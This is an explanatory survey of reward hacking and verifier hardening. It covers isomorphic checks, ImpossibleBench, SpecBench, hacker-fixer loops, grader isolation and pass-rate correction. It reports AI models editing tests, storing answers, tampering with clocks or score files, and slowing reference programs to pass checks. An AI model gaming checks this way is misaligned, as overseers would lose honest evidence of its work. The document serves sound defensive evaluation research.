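*Isomorphic verification* detects shortcut answers by checking the same output again after renaming the objects. Train 0 might become t1 and its car c1, while the colours, other attributes and directions stay the same. A rule about red cars still works, but an answer that names train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. The check uses the metamorphic relation that renaming the trains must not change whether a rule is right. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes the extensional check on the original names and fails the isomorphic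 one. The method needs neither a second answer from the model nor access to its reasoning.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles in four groups of increasing difficulty. The table gives results for all the puzzles and for the hardest 250. The overall percentages of correct rules are averages of the rounded figures for the four groups.

| Model | Right rules, all | Shortcuts, all | Right rules, hardest 250 | Shortcuts, hardest 250 |
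|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 4 | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 55% | 0 | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 68% | 32 | 23% | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 80% | 84 | 44% | 59 |
| GPT-5-nano | 47% | 368 | 3% | 184 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 45% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 39% | 13 | 2% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 0 | 1% | 0 |

As GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort went from low to medium to high, the number of shortcuts it submitted rose from 0 to 32 to 84. (Helff and colleagues give 84 in the text, but the counts for the four groups add up to 83.) The extra effort also produced about 250 more right rules, so most of the improvement was real. Shortcuts were concentrated on the hardest puzzles, where right rules were rare. GPT-5-nano found the right rule for only 3% of these puzzles and submitted a shortcut for 74%.

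Some shortcuts listed the eastbound trains, while others looked more like rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has a car from a long list of car names. A person reading quickly might mistake this for a general rule, but it fails when the cars are renamed.

Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because they found none in models they believe were trained without it. This comparison is suggestive at best, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more RLVR training, did take some.

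Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, identically except that one was rewarded by the extensional check and the other by the isomorphic check. In the run with the extensional check, both rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the extensional reward kept rising while the isomorphic reward levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the run with the isomorphic check, the gap stayed near zero.

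Since only the reward differed, the weaker check is the likely cause of the shortcuts. But the experiment covered one model and one kind of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to larger models or other kinds of reasoning. Renaming wouldn't catch every answer that avoids finding the pattern. A model could list the eastbound trains by description, such as "a short red car followed by a long blue one", and the descriptions would still be true after the names changed. Testing the rule on trains outside the puzzle would expose many such answers.

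### Loopholes that search finds without training

A search can exploit a check even if the model's weights never change. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, keeps a collection of programs and uses a language model to vary the highest-scoring ones. An evaluator, usually a program written by the user, scores the new versions, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). In most experiments, each program was itself a search method with a fixed time to find the best mathematical object it could. A single call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of candidates being tested.

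AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most problems and improved on several. But Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of finding a genuine solution. Some of these faults came from unreliable answers by cheap language models. Others arose when the evaluator checked a condition that must hold everywhere, such as positivity, only at separate points.

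A constructed example shows how that can happen. Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The evaluator tests the function at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = 1 − 5 sin²(10πx)

equals 1 at all eleven points, so it passes. Halfway between them it falls to −4, and its average is −1.5. A function that is never negative can't have an average below 0, so this invalid answer beats every valid one.

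Random test points would expose this function almost immediately, because it is negative on about 70% of the interval. But if the evaluator used the same random points in every round, the search could find another function that is negative only between them. The earlier formula for the probability of missing a fault, (1 − e)^n, assumes that the output doesn't depend on the test inputs, which isn't true when a search repeatedly scores candidates on the same inputs.

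Search can even replace a better program with a worse one. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a program that reads JSON, a common data format, to the core of an operating system. The agents could run visible tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately. A hidden test may require all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues use the difference between the two pass rates,

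gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate,

as their measure of reward hacking.

In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. It produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it produced a 2,900-line program that contained stored answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of them, but none of the hidden ones. The search method selected this program because it compared candidates only by their scores on the visible tests.

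Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking but say that the agent did not do it deliberately, which makes it closer to an ordinary bug that the visible tests missed. The gap between visible and hidden test scores therefore measures how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, not how often agents game them.

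Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap. Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap for the database from 35 to 9 points but increased it for the C compiler by 25 points. The newest models tested included GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

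### What coding agents do when they cannot pass legitimately

A high score on visible tests can come from gaming or from ordinary mistakes. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) separate the two by making tests that contradict the written task. They altered tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, such as 5 where the task requires 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both values. They instruct the model to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. Any pass violates these instructions, so the ideal pass rate is zero.

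GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. When Claude models passed the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they mostly did so by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that behaved differently when it detected a test.

The instructions made a large difference on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strict one, and o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

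Letting the model end a conflicting SWE-bench task by requesting human intervention also helped. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests reduced the rate to almost zero but also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and prevented models from editing them, but some models still passed in other ways.

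These rates come from tasks that were impossible to pass legitimately, so they can't be used to estimate how often models game ordinary tasks. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Models have also gamed solvable tasks. In June 2025, METR reported in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* that models such as o3 cheated in increasingly sophisticated ways on its research engineering tests. According to Zhong and colleagues, one method was to interfere with the clock that the scoring program relied on.

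Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested newer models by planting loopholes in text-based games. For example, a folder might contain a hidden file with the solution, or game code with a bug that the player could exploit. A program recorded every use of a loophole. Each run consisted of three games, and the twelve models used a loophole in 17.2% of runs on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Just opening the hidden solution file counted, so in some of these cases the agent may have been looking through a folder without intending to cheat.

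In separate experiments with five models, Roth and colleagues found that the hacking rate mostly rose as the games became harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate but not to zero. Many existing tasks have loopholes that nobody planted. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for exploits and confirmed exploits in 22% of 1,860 agent tasks.

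The studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models game checks more. In ImpossibleBench they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In SpecBench weaker models had larger gaps, and in the train puzzles GPT-5-nano took far more shortcuts than GPT-5. One possible explanation for all three results is that a model has a reason to game a check when it can't solve the task, and succeeds if it can find a loophole. Weak models can easily list trains, and they have more unsolved puzzles where they could use that shortcut. No model can solve an ImpossibleBench task, so cheating there depends on the ability to find a way around the tests.

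### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Zhang's study found almost no harm from training on weak tests. It used MBPP, the original version of the MBPP+ exercises, which has about three tests per exercise. In one set of runs, a model was rewarded for passing those tests, and in the other for passing the extra tests from MBPP+ instead, about 105 per exercise. Both sets used the same model, exercises and amount of training. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones counted as a false accept.

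Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the criteria for judging it before collecting the data. A loss of less than 1.5 percentage points on new exercises would count as small. After 400 training steps, the model trained on the stricter tests was 0.20 points ahead on new exercises, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that were false accepts stayed at about 15% throughout training.

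This happened even though the weak tests accepted bad programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded false accepts in the main experiment and judged 48% of them actually wrong (confidence interval 36% to 61%). The rest had other explanations, such as an extra test that wrongly rejected correct code. In about 12% of the groups of answers with at least one pass, every passing answer was a false accept, so training on those groups reinforced only false accepts.

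Even so, the model did not appear to learn a trick for passing. Zhang sampled programs from the models before training and found most of the same mistakes. The largest group of programs that were actually wrong contained 55 from a single exercise, and no two were the same. Training rewarded existing errors but did not increase their share of the passes. This resembles the simplified model of training, in which the ratio of false accepts to right answers stays the same.

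Zhang's false accepts were also predictable. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the exercises this audit flagged, 46% of the programs rewarded during training were false accepts, compared with 2% on the others.

Experiments with two other small models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B, also found no rise in false accepts, even in new runs of 800 steps. The longer test was sensitive enough for this result to be informative for DeepSeek-Coder, but for Llama it would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

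All three models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks. Zhang is the sole author and discloses that language models ran much of the analysis and drafted the text, so independent replication would be valuable.

The result is still compatible with that of Helff and colleagues. Their model was larger, and listing the trains was a single trick that worked on every puzzle, whereas Zhang's false accepts were mostly separate mistakes in separate exercises. Training is more likely to reinforce a method than unrelated errors, so a designer who finds false accepts in a check should ask whether one method would produce them on many tasks.

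### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to exploit one check might also behave badly elsewhere. Zhang cites *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), as evidence that a model that learns to hack its reward can become *misaligned* (acting against its developers' intentions) much more broadly.

Zhao and colleagues cite several related results. Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that gaming could escalate from simple forms to severe ones. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning exploited testing software, and that the behaviour transferred to other domains. Khalifa and colleagues found in 2026 that when only 1% of the examples used to fine-tune a model involved cheating, later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards led to severe reward hacking.

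Zhang argues that this evidence may not apply to every false accept. In Zhang's reading, the misalignment found by MacDiarmid and colleagues depends on the model's behaviour having the meaning of cheating. A program that happens to pass despite an ordinary bug has no such meaning, so rewarding it may not encourage cheating elsewhere, though Zhang's experiment did not test this. If the argument is right, a compiler that looks up stored answers is a greater concern than a sorting program that loses repeated numbers, even if both pass the same weak tests.

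Roth and colleagues found signs of persistence and narrowness in models that had already finished training. When three models played ten word-guessing games in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had used a loophole once almost always used it again. This may just be because it now knew where the solution was. The models were much less consistent across different loopholes. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's secret instructions in 60% of runs but opened hidden solutions in only 10%. GPT-OSS-120B exploited bugs in the game code in 44% of runs and never read the opponent's instructions.

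A developer therefore can't infer from one kind of loophole how a model will treat another. But these comparisons don't refute the finding of MacDiarmid and colleagues, which concerns how training changes a model. A low rate of gaming after further training may not mean that the model has lost the ability to game. In work by Beigi and colleagues that Zhang cites, training with the true reward reduced the rate of hacking to 3%, but the model kept the underlying capability.

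## Testing and hardening a check before it is used

Before using a check to grade or train a system, an evaluator can find many of the check's errors by running it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. The order of the steps matters because a repair that removes false accepts can add false rejects.

1. Run the check on several correct solutions that differ in method, format or result. Any rejection is a false reject. The reference solution alone isn't enough, because the author of the check probably had it in mind.
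2. Run the check on outputs known to be wrong. Begin with trivial ones, such as an empty list or a program that does nothing. Then add mutants, which are correct solutions broken on purpose, and plausible mistakes, such as the wrong answers of weaker models. Any acceptance is a false accept.
3. Let an adversary, either a person or a model, search for more outputs that pass without doing the task.
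4. Repair the check so that it rejects what the adversary found.
5. Rerun all the earlier outputs, especially the correct ones, and return to step 3. Stop when the adversary finds nothing within a budget set in advance.

Two rates summarize the test results. The false accept rate is the share of tested wrong outputs that the check accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of tested correct outputs that it rejects.

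### A small example

*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai et al., 2026) uses a task where a program must find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. A variant with several correct answers illustrates the procedure. A shop has four items that cost 3, 2, 4 and 3 euros, and a customer wants two different items that cost exactly 6 euros together. The output is the positions of the two items, counted from 0, in either order. The four correct outputs are [1, 2], [2, 1], [0, 3] and [3, 0].

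The evaluator also prepares six wrong outputs. One is the empty list. Two others, [0, 1] and [2, 3], list items with the wrong total price, 5 and 7 euros respectively. The output [2, 4] gives the prices instead of the positions, and [0, 0] and [3, 3] use the same item twice.

The first version of the check, written in Python, requires two positions whose prices add up to 6. It accepts all the correct outputs but also [0, 0] and [3, 3]. To exclude these, the evaluator requires the first position to be smaller than the second. When the evaluator reruns the correct outputs, the check now rejects [2, 1] and [3, 0]. The evaluator then requires only that the positions differ, which removes these false rejections.

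An adversary then submits [−4, 0]. Python counts negative positions from the end of the list, so −4 and 0 are different numbers that refer to the same item. The evaluator adds the condition that both positions lie between 0 and 3. The table includes this seventh wrong output. The table's first row shows how a comparison with one reference answer would have performed.

| Check | False accepts | False rejects |
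|---|---|---|
| Output equals [1, 2] | 0 of 7 | 3 of 4 |
| Prices add up to 6 | 3 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Also, first position is smaller | 1 of 7 | 2 of 4 |
| Instead, positions differ | 1 of 7 | 0 of 4 |
| Also, both positions are between 0 and 3 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 4 |

Zero errors in so few cases would normally be weak evidence that a check works. Even if the seven wrong outputs were a random sample, a false accept rate of 35% would still be compatible with rejecting all seven. Here the final conditions restate the request, so the evaluator can see that they are right. Most checks are too complicated to confirm by reading and need many more test cases.

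### Where to get wrong outputs

*Mutation testing* is the traditional way to produce wrong programs. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) explains that developers make small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", and run its tests on each changed version, or *mutant*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so the tests should accept those mutants and the score should leave them out.

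Mechanical changes often produce mistakes that are easy to catch. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes how to get harder ones by giving a language model the problem, a correct solution and the existing tests, and asking it for a wrong program that passes those tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) introduces PROBE, a system that uses both kinds of mutant to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. It applies 32 types of mechanical change to the repaired code and asks a model for ten variants per task. The model only proposes variants and new tests, and PROBE runs them to decide which to keep.

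Property checks need two kinds of mutant. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) uses "property mutants", which a model writes to violate one particular property. If such a mutant passes, the test doesn't properly enforce the property. The second kind is a wrong program that satisfies the property, which shows that the property is too weak. Rewriting the test code would not have caught the empty-list program for LC0033, for example, because it satisfied the property.

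An evaluator can also alter outputs directly. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a program on an input, records the output and has a model change it. One of its programs returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] the output is 5, and the altered outputs are 14, 100 and 3. For the empty list, the altered output is 99. A weak specification, which requires only that the result for a non-empty list be no smaller than any number in it, rejects one of these four wrong outputs. If the specification also requires the result to come from the list, it rejects three. It still accepts 99 for the empty list, because both conditions apply only to non-empty lists.

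Chen, Dai and colleagues get more realistic mistakes by asking three models for ten solutions to each of 2,494 programming problems. They keep the outputs that disagree with the known answers, an average of 67.8 per problem. This method and the previous one both assume that each input has a single right output. If an input has several, some of the supposedly wrong outputs may be correct, and a check that accepts them will look worse than it is.

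New tests can also add false rejects. In *AdverMCTS* (2026), a model writes tests to expose faults in programs written by another model. The tests found 56.7% of the faults that an ordinary search had missed, but they rejected 16.1% of the correct programs. *SWE-ABS* reports that one in five AI-written patches that had passed the original tests was wrong, but that figure depends on the new tests not rejecting correct patches.

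### Fuzzing a training verifier

*Fuzzing* means testing a program with many automatically generated inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to checks of the kind that supply rewards in RLVR. Ray wrote checks for maths answers, short programs and tool calls, which are the structured messages a model uses to operate other software. Ray made a deliberately faulty version and a strict version of each check, and was most interested in the cases that only the faulty version accepted.

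The faulty maths check accepted an answer if the first number in the text was right, even if the final answer was wrong. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28. Adding a rule against contradictory answers made no difference, but then comparing numbers more exactly eliminated the remaining errors. In a separate test with 20 programs, 16 of them wrong, the faulty check accepted all 20, while the strict check accepted only the 4 correct ones.

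Ray also tested existing tools on 60 wrong answers and 40 correct ones. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of the wrong answers, and a stricter checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none. Both accepted all 40 correct answers. But the stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify, so it may reject correct answers in formats that were not among the 40. The ten wrong answers that math-verify accepted contained the right value but no marked final answer, so they are false accepts only if the task required one.

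A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to read any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it can recognize a wrong call. A check that rejects everything never makes a false accept, and the first step of the procedure guards against such misleading results.

In these experiments, a simple search that saw only the check's verdicts found a false accept in the faulty maths check within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. The experiments don't show whether the strict checks would withstand a capable model, because the search chose from a fixed set of templates. The faults were also Ray's own, and finding no false accepts on the generated cases doesn't rule out false accepts on other cases.

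### Hacker-fixer loops

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which three AI agents find and repair flaws in a check. The *hacker* tries to pass the check without doing the task. The *fixer* edits the check to reject the exploit. The *solver* then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the edit only if the solver passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out.

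The hacker can read the check's source code, although the agents that the check will later grade cannot. This helps a weak hacker find exploits that a stronger one might miss. In KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, the score depends on how much faster the submission runs than a reference program. A hacker that had read the scoring formula slowed down the reference program instead, and the check reported a speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the source used this method.

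Zhong, Segal and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, then tested the hardened checks against stronger models that had not seen them. On KernelBench, the attack success rate fell from 76% to 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to 0% for Claude Opus 4.7. They measured this on one task, but all the tasks use the same checking code.

At first, however, the final KernelBench check also rejected every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution in place of the solver. This solution never used the standard function for loading custom code, so it still passed after the fixer blocked that function. The researchers then showed the fixer some of the rejected honest solutions and had it loosen the check. Afterwards, between 92% and 98% of honest solutions passed, depending on the model, and the attacks still failed.

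On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where a model acted as the solver, the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 39% to 17%. When the researchers described known exploits to Gemini, the rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, debugging a statistical model, the fixer had added a test that compared intermediate results with a reference. The test blocked an exploit but also rejected honest solutions that had changed how the model was fitted. A check can therefore reject some honest solutions even if one solver run has passed it.

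Changing a check doesn't help if the evidence it needs is missing. For example, one task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but in that test environment, ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result. The evaluator therefore has to change the environment or drop the task.

### Preparing checks for stronger models

In October 2026, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues extended this loop and added safeguards against false rejects. Before accepting a repair, their system checks whether the edit changes what the task requires. It reruns earlier honest solutions, then has a solver attempt the task without seeing any of them. In one case, the repaired check accepted all 11 earlier solutions but rejected a new one that needed an additional file. The fixer then allowed that file and kept the protection against the exploit.

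The researchers hardened most of the checks with GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, and tested them with three stronger ones. The table gives the attackers' success rates per attempt before and after hardening. The attackers had instructions to cheat, so these figures don't measure how often models would cheat on their own.

| Tasks and model tested | Attacks without seeing the check | Attacks after reading the check | Honest attempts that passed |
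|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
| SETA, Claude Opus 5 | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |
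| SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% → 27.5% | 92.9% → 71.8% | 92.5% → 84.5% |

The repairs work fairly well against stronger models that can't see the check's source code, but Claude Opus 5 still got past the check in well over half of its attempts after reading the code. An evaluator should therefore assume that a hardened check will fail if its code leaks.

Honest success rates changed by at most two points on Terminal-Bench. On SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, they fell by 4 to 8 points, which suggests new false rejects. Part of this decline may be desirable, because the rates count every pass, and some supposedly honest attempts may have passed by using an exploit that the new check blocks.

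Removing all three safeguards from the Terminal-Bench checks lowered the pass rate of Claude Opus 5's honest attempts from 91.2% to 71.2%. It also lowered the success rate of attacks the model made after reading the check, from 63.1% to 57.5%. An evaluator who measured only the attacks would therefore have judged the checks slightly more secure without the safeguards and chosen the worse version.

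Searching for attacks again after each repair also helped. For comparison, the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task's original check and repaired the check against all of them at once. Claude Opus 5, after reading the checks, succeeded in 83.3% of its attacks on these, compared with 63.1% on checks from the full loop with the same safeguards. Some exploits become apparent only after a repair has closed an easier route.

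The number of vulnerable tasks remains uncertain. The June and October papers both describe an audit that produced 3,632 successful attacks, but they count the affected tasks differently. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the June paper reports 13 vulnerable tasks out of 89 and the October paper reports 47.

### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

The loops look for wrong outputs that pass, whereas *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for tasks whose tests contradict the description, so that any output that follows the description fails. One agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in Lean. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects them to the specification. Lean then checks whether the specified behaviour would fail a test. If so, the system produces a proof that anyone can check without trusting the models.

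Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on SWE-bench tasks whose tests they had altered. Claude Fable 5 had the highest detection rate, 72.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol proved a contradiction for 51.1% of the tasks, wrongly reported no contradiction for 8.1%, and reached no conclusion for 34.9%. When the same model only read each task and gave a verdict, it missed 39.8% of the contradictions.

The proof covers only the formal translations. In a manual audit, 52 of 60 proofs faithfully represented the task and its tests. SpecGuard flagged 6.0% of the unaltered tasks, compared with 2.3% when the model gave a verdict directly. Some of these flags may be correct, because SWE-bench's original tests don't always match the request. Of 22 real contradictions from GitHub, SpecGuard detected nine and proved eight of them.

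SpecGuard doesn't repair the check, so it can't make the check reject more correct outputs. But an evaluator who discards every flagged task will lose some sound ones. SpecGuard also doesn't protect against a model that exploits a weak test in a consistent task.

### What each defence prevents

Hidden tests prevent a system from storing the answers to the cases it will face. They don't prevent a search that learns from repeated test results, as Ray's experiment shows. They can also leave an honest system with no way to test its work. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin therefore often supply public sample tests and usually grade with different, hidden ones.

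*Inputs generated at grading time* prevent stored answers from working, even if earlier inputs have leaked. In Zeng, Liu and Lin's task of speeding up an encryption library, an attacker stored the outputs for repeated inputs and achieved a reported speedup of 194 times on one function, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The revised check changes the input on every timed call. Isomorphic verification uses the same principle when it renames the trains after the model has answered.

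New inputs have no stored answers, so the check needs either a trusted program or a property that it can test on any input. The generator must produce only valid inputs.

*Isolating the grader* from the code it tests prevents tampering. While trying to break their own checks, Zeng, Liu and Lin found that a submitted program could overwrite the file containing its score. Another program read the expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases that way. Their checks now run in a separate environment, and the submitted code runs under an account that cannot open the score file or the expected outputs.

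How well isolation protects a grader depends on which files it accepts from the agent. In one task that Zeng, Zhong and colleagues hardened, the isolated grader at first copied the agent's whole project folder, including the tests, so the agent could still replace the tests. The loop then limited the copying to the one file the agent had to change and gave the grader its own tests.

In their experiments with Claude Opus 5, known exploits succeeded after hardening in 5.2% of attempts with isolation and 82.0% without it. But isolation doesn't correct a weak property. When it was the only change, attackers who had read the check still succeeded 96.1% of the time.

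### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős combines several of these defences with formal proof. Epoch AI released it in September 2026 with 68 conjectures from the Erdős Problems website, all of which were still unsolved the month before. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. A false conjecture is therefore still a solvable task, unlike a search for an object that doesn't exist. The exception would be a conjecture that can be neither proved nor disproved from Lean's axioms.

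The model works in one container, a closed software environment in which it can change anything. A second container holds a clean copy of Lean and a proof checker called Comparator. Neither container has network access, and only the text of the submitted proof passes from the first to the second. Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the statement in a trusted copy of the conjecture. It also checks which axioms the proof uses and replays every step through Lean's *kernel*, the core program that checks whether a proof is valid.

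Adamczewski and Bloom list six classes of attack that this design is meant to defeat.

| Attack | Defence |
|---|---|
| Altering the agent's copy of Lean or the conjecture | Only the text of the proof leaves the agent's container |
| Running harmful code while Lean processes the proof | This happens in a sandbox with little write access, and Comparator reaches its verdict outside it |
| Proving a different statement | The statement must match the trusted copy |
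| Redefining a term that the conjecture uses | All definitions behind the statement must match the trusted copies |
| Assuming the result | The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Bypassing the kernel | Comparator replays the whole proof through the kernel |

The benchmark still depends on the Lean kernel, Comparator and its sandbox working correctly. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI concedes that Lean surely has bugs but expects them to cause incorrect proofs to be accepted only very rarely.

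Mistakes in formalizing the conjectures seem a greater risk. Contributors to an open-source project had already formalized 50 of them, and AI formalized the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI acknowledges that errors may remain and is seeking further expert review. None of the six defences would catch a mistake in the trusted copy, so a model could solve an easier problem than intended, as Aristotle did with problem 124.

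Formal proof also limits which problems the benchmark can include. It must be possible to state each conjecture using Lean's mathematical library, with at most a few short additions. Some questions need rewording to fit the yes-or-no format. For example, one open question asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number.

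A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a known result that was missing from the library. The benchmark gives no credit for showing that a conjecture would imply a famous open problem, which mathematicians might consider the definitive result. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore warn that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability.

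In the first results, each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), proving one and disproving the other. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but that result didn't count because it cost $405.

With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 at least once. All its attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom report the additional solutions separately because these attempts did not follow the benchmark's rules.

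## Reading a pass rate

Even a hardened check makes some errors, so the share of outputs that pass is not the share that are correct. The difference depends on how often the check passes incorrect outputs, how often it fails correct ones, and how often the system is right, which is usually what the evaluator wants to find out.

### How much to believe a pass

Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, s the chance that a correct output passes, and f the chance that a wrong output passes. So f is the false accept rate, and s is 1 minus the false reject rate. Correct outputs that pass make up a share ps of all outputs, and wrong outputs that pass make up (1 − p)f. The observed pass rate r is their sum,

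r = ps + (1 − p)f,

and the chance that a passing output is correct is

P(correct given pass) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The table applies a check with s = 0.9 and f = 0.05 to 1,000 outputs from each of two systems.

| | System that is right 30% of the time | System that is right 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 300 | 20 |
| Correct outputs that pass | 270 | 18 |
| Wrong outputs | 700 | 980 |
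| Wrong outputs that pass | 35 | 49 |
| Share of passes that are correct | 89% | 27% |

A pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by s/f, the pass rate of correct outputs divided by that of incorrect ones. For this check the ratio is 18, so if fewer than about 5% of a system's outputs are correct (odds below 1 to 18), most passes are false accepts. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, because even an accurate test flags more healthy people than sick ones.

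An average pass rate over a whole benchmark can hide differences in how reliable the passes are. A system may be right on nearly all the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, so its passes on the hard tasks are the least reliable. Those passes also attract the most attention, so an evaluator with time to inspect only a few should start with them.

### Correcting the pass rate

Since r = f + p(s − f), an evaluator who knows s and f can work backwards to the share of correct outputs:

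p = (r − f) / (s − f).

The first system in the table has a pass rate of 30.5%, and (0.305 − 0.05) / 0.85 recovers 30%. The second has a pass rate of 6.7%, and the same calculation recovers 2%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is.

The formula requires s to be larger than f, since a check that passes right and wrong outputs equally often provides no information. It also requires accurate values of both. These can be estimated by running the check on outputs already known to be right or wrong, but when the pass rate is low, the result is very sensitive to errors in f. With a pass rate of 6.7%, changing f from 5% to 3% would give an estimate of 4.3% correct outputs, while changing it to 6% would give 0.8%. At 7%, the estimate would be negative. The same changes in f would only move the estimate for the first system between 32% and 28%.

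A more serious problem is that f can differ between systems. Suppose system A is right 30% of the time and 5% of its wrong outputs pass. System B is right only 25% of the time, but 20% of its wrong outputs pass because it often finds a loophole. With s = 0.9 for both, A passes 30.5% of the time and B 37.5%. Correcting both with f = 0.05 gives 30% for A and 38% for B. The weaker system still looks better because using the same s and f for every system can never change their order.

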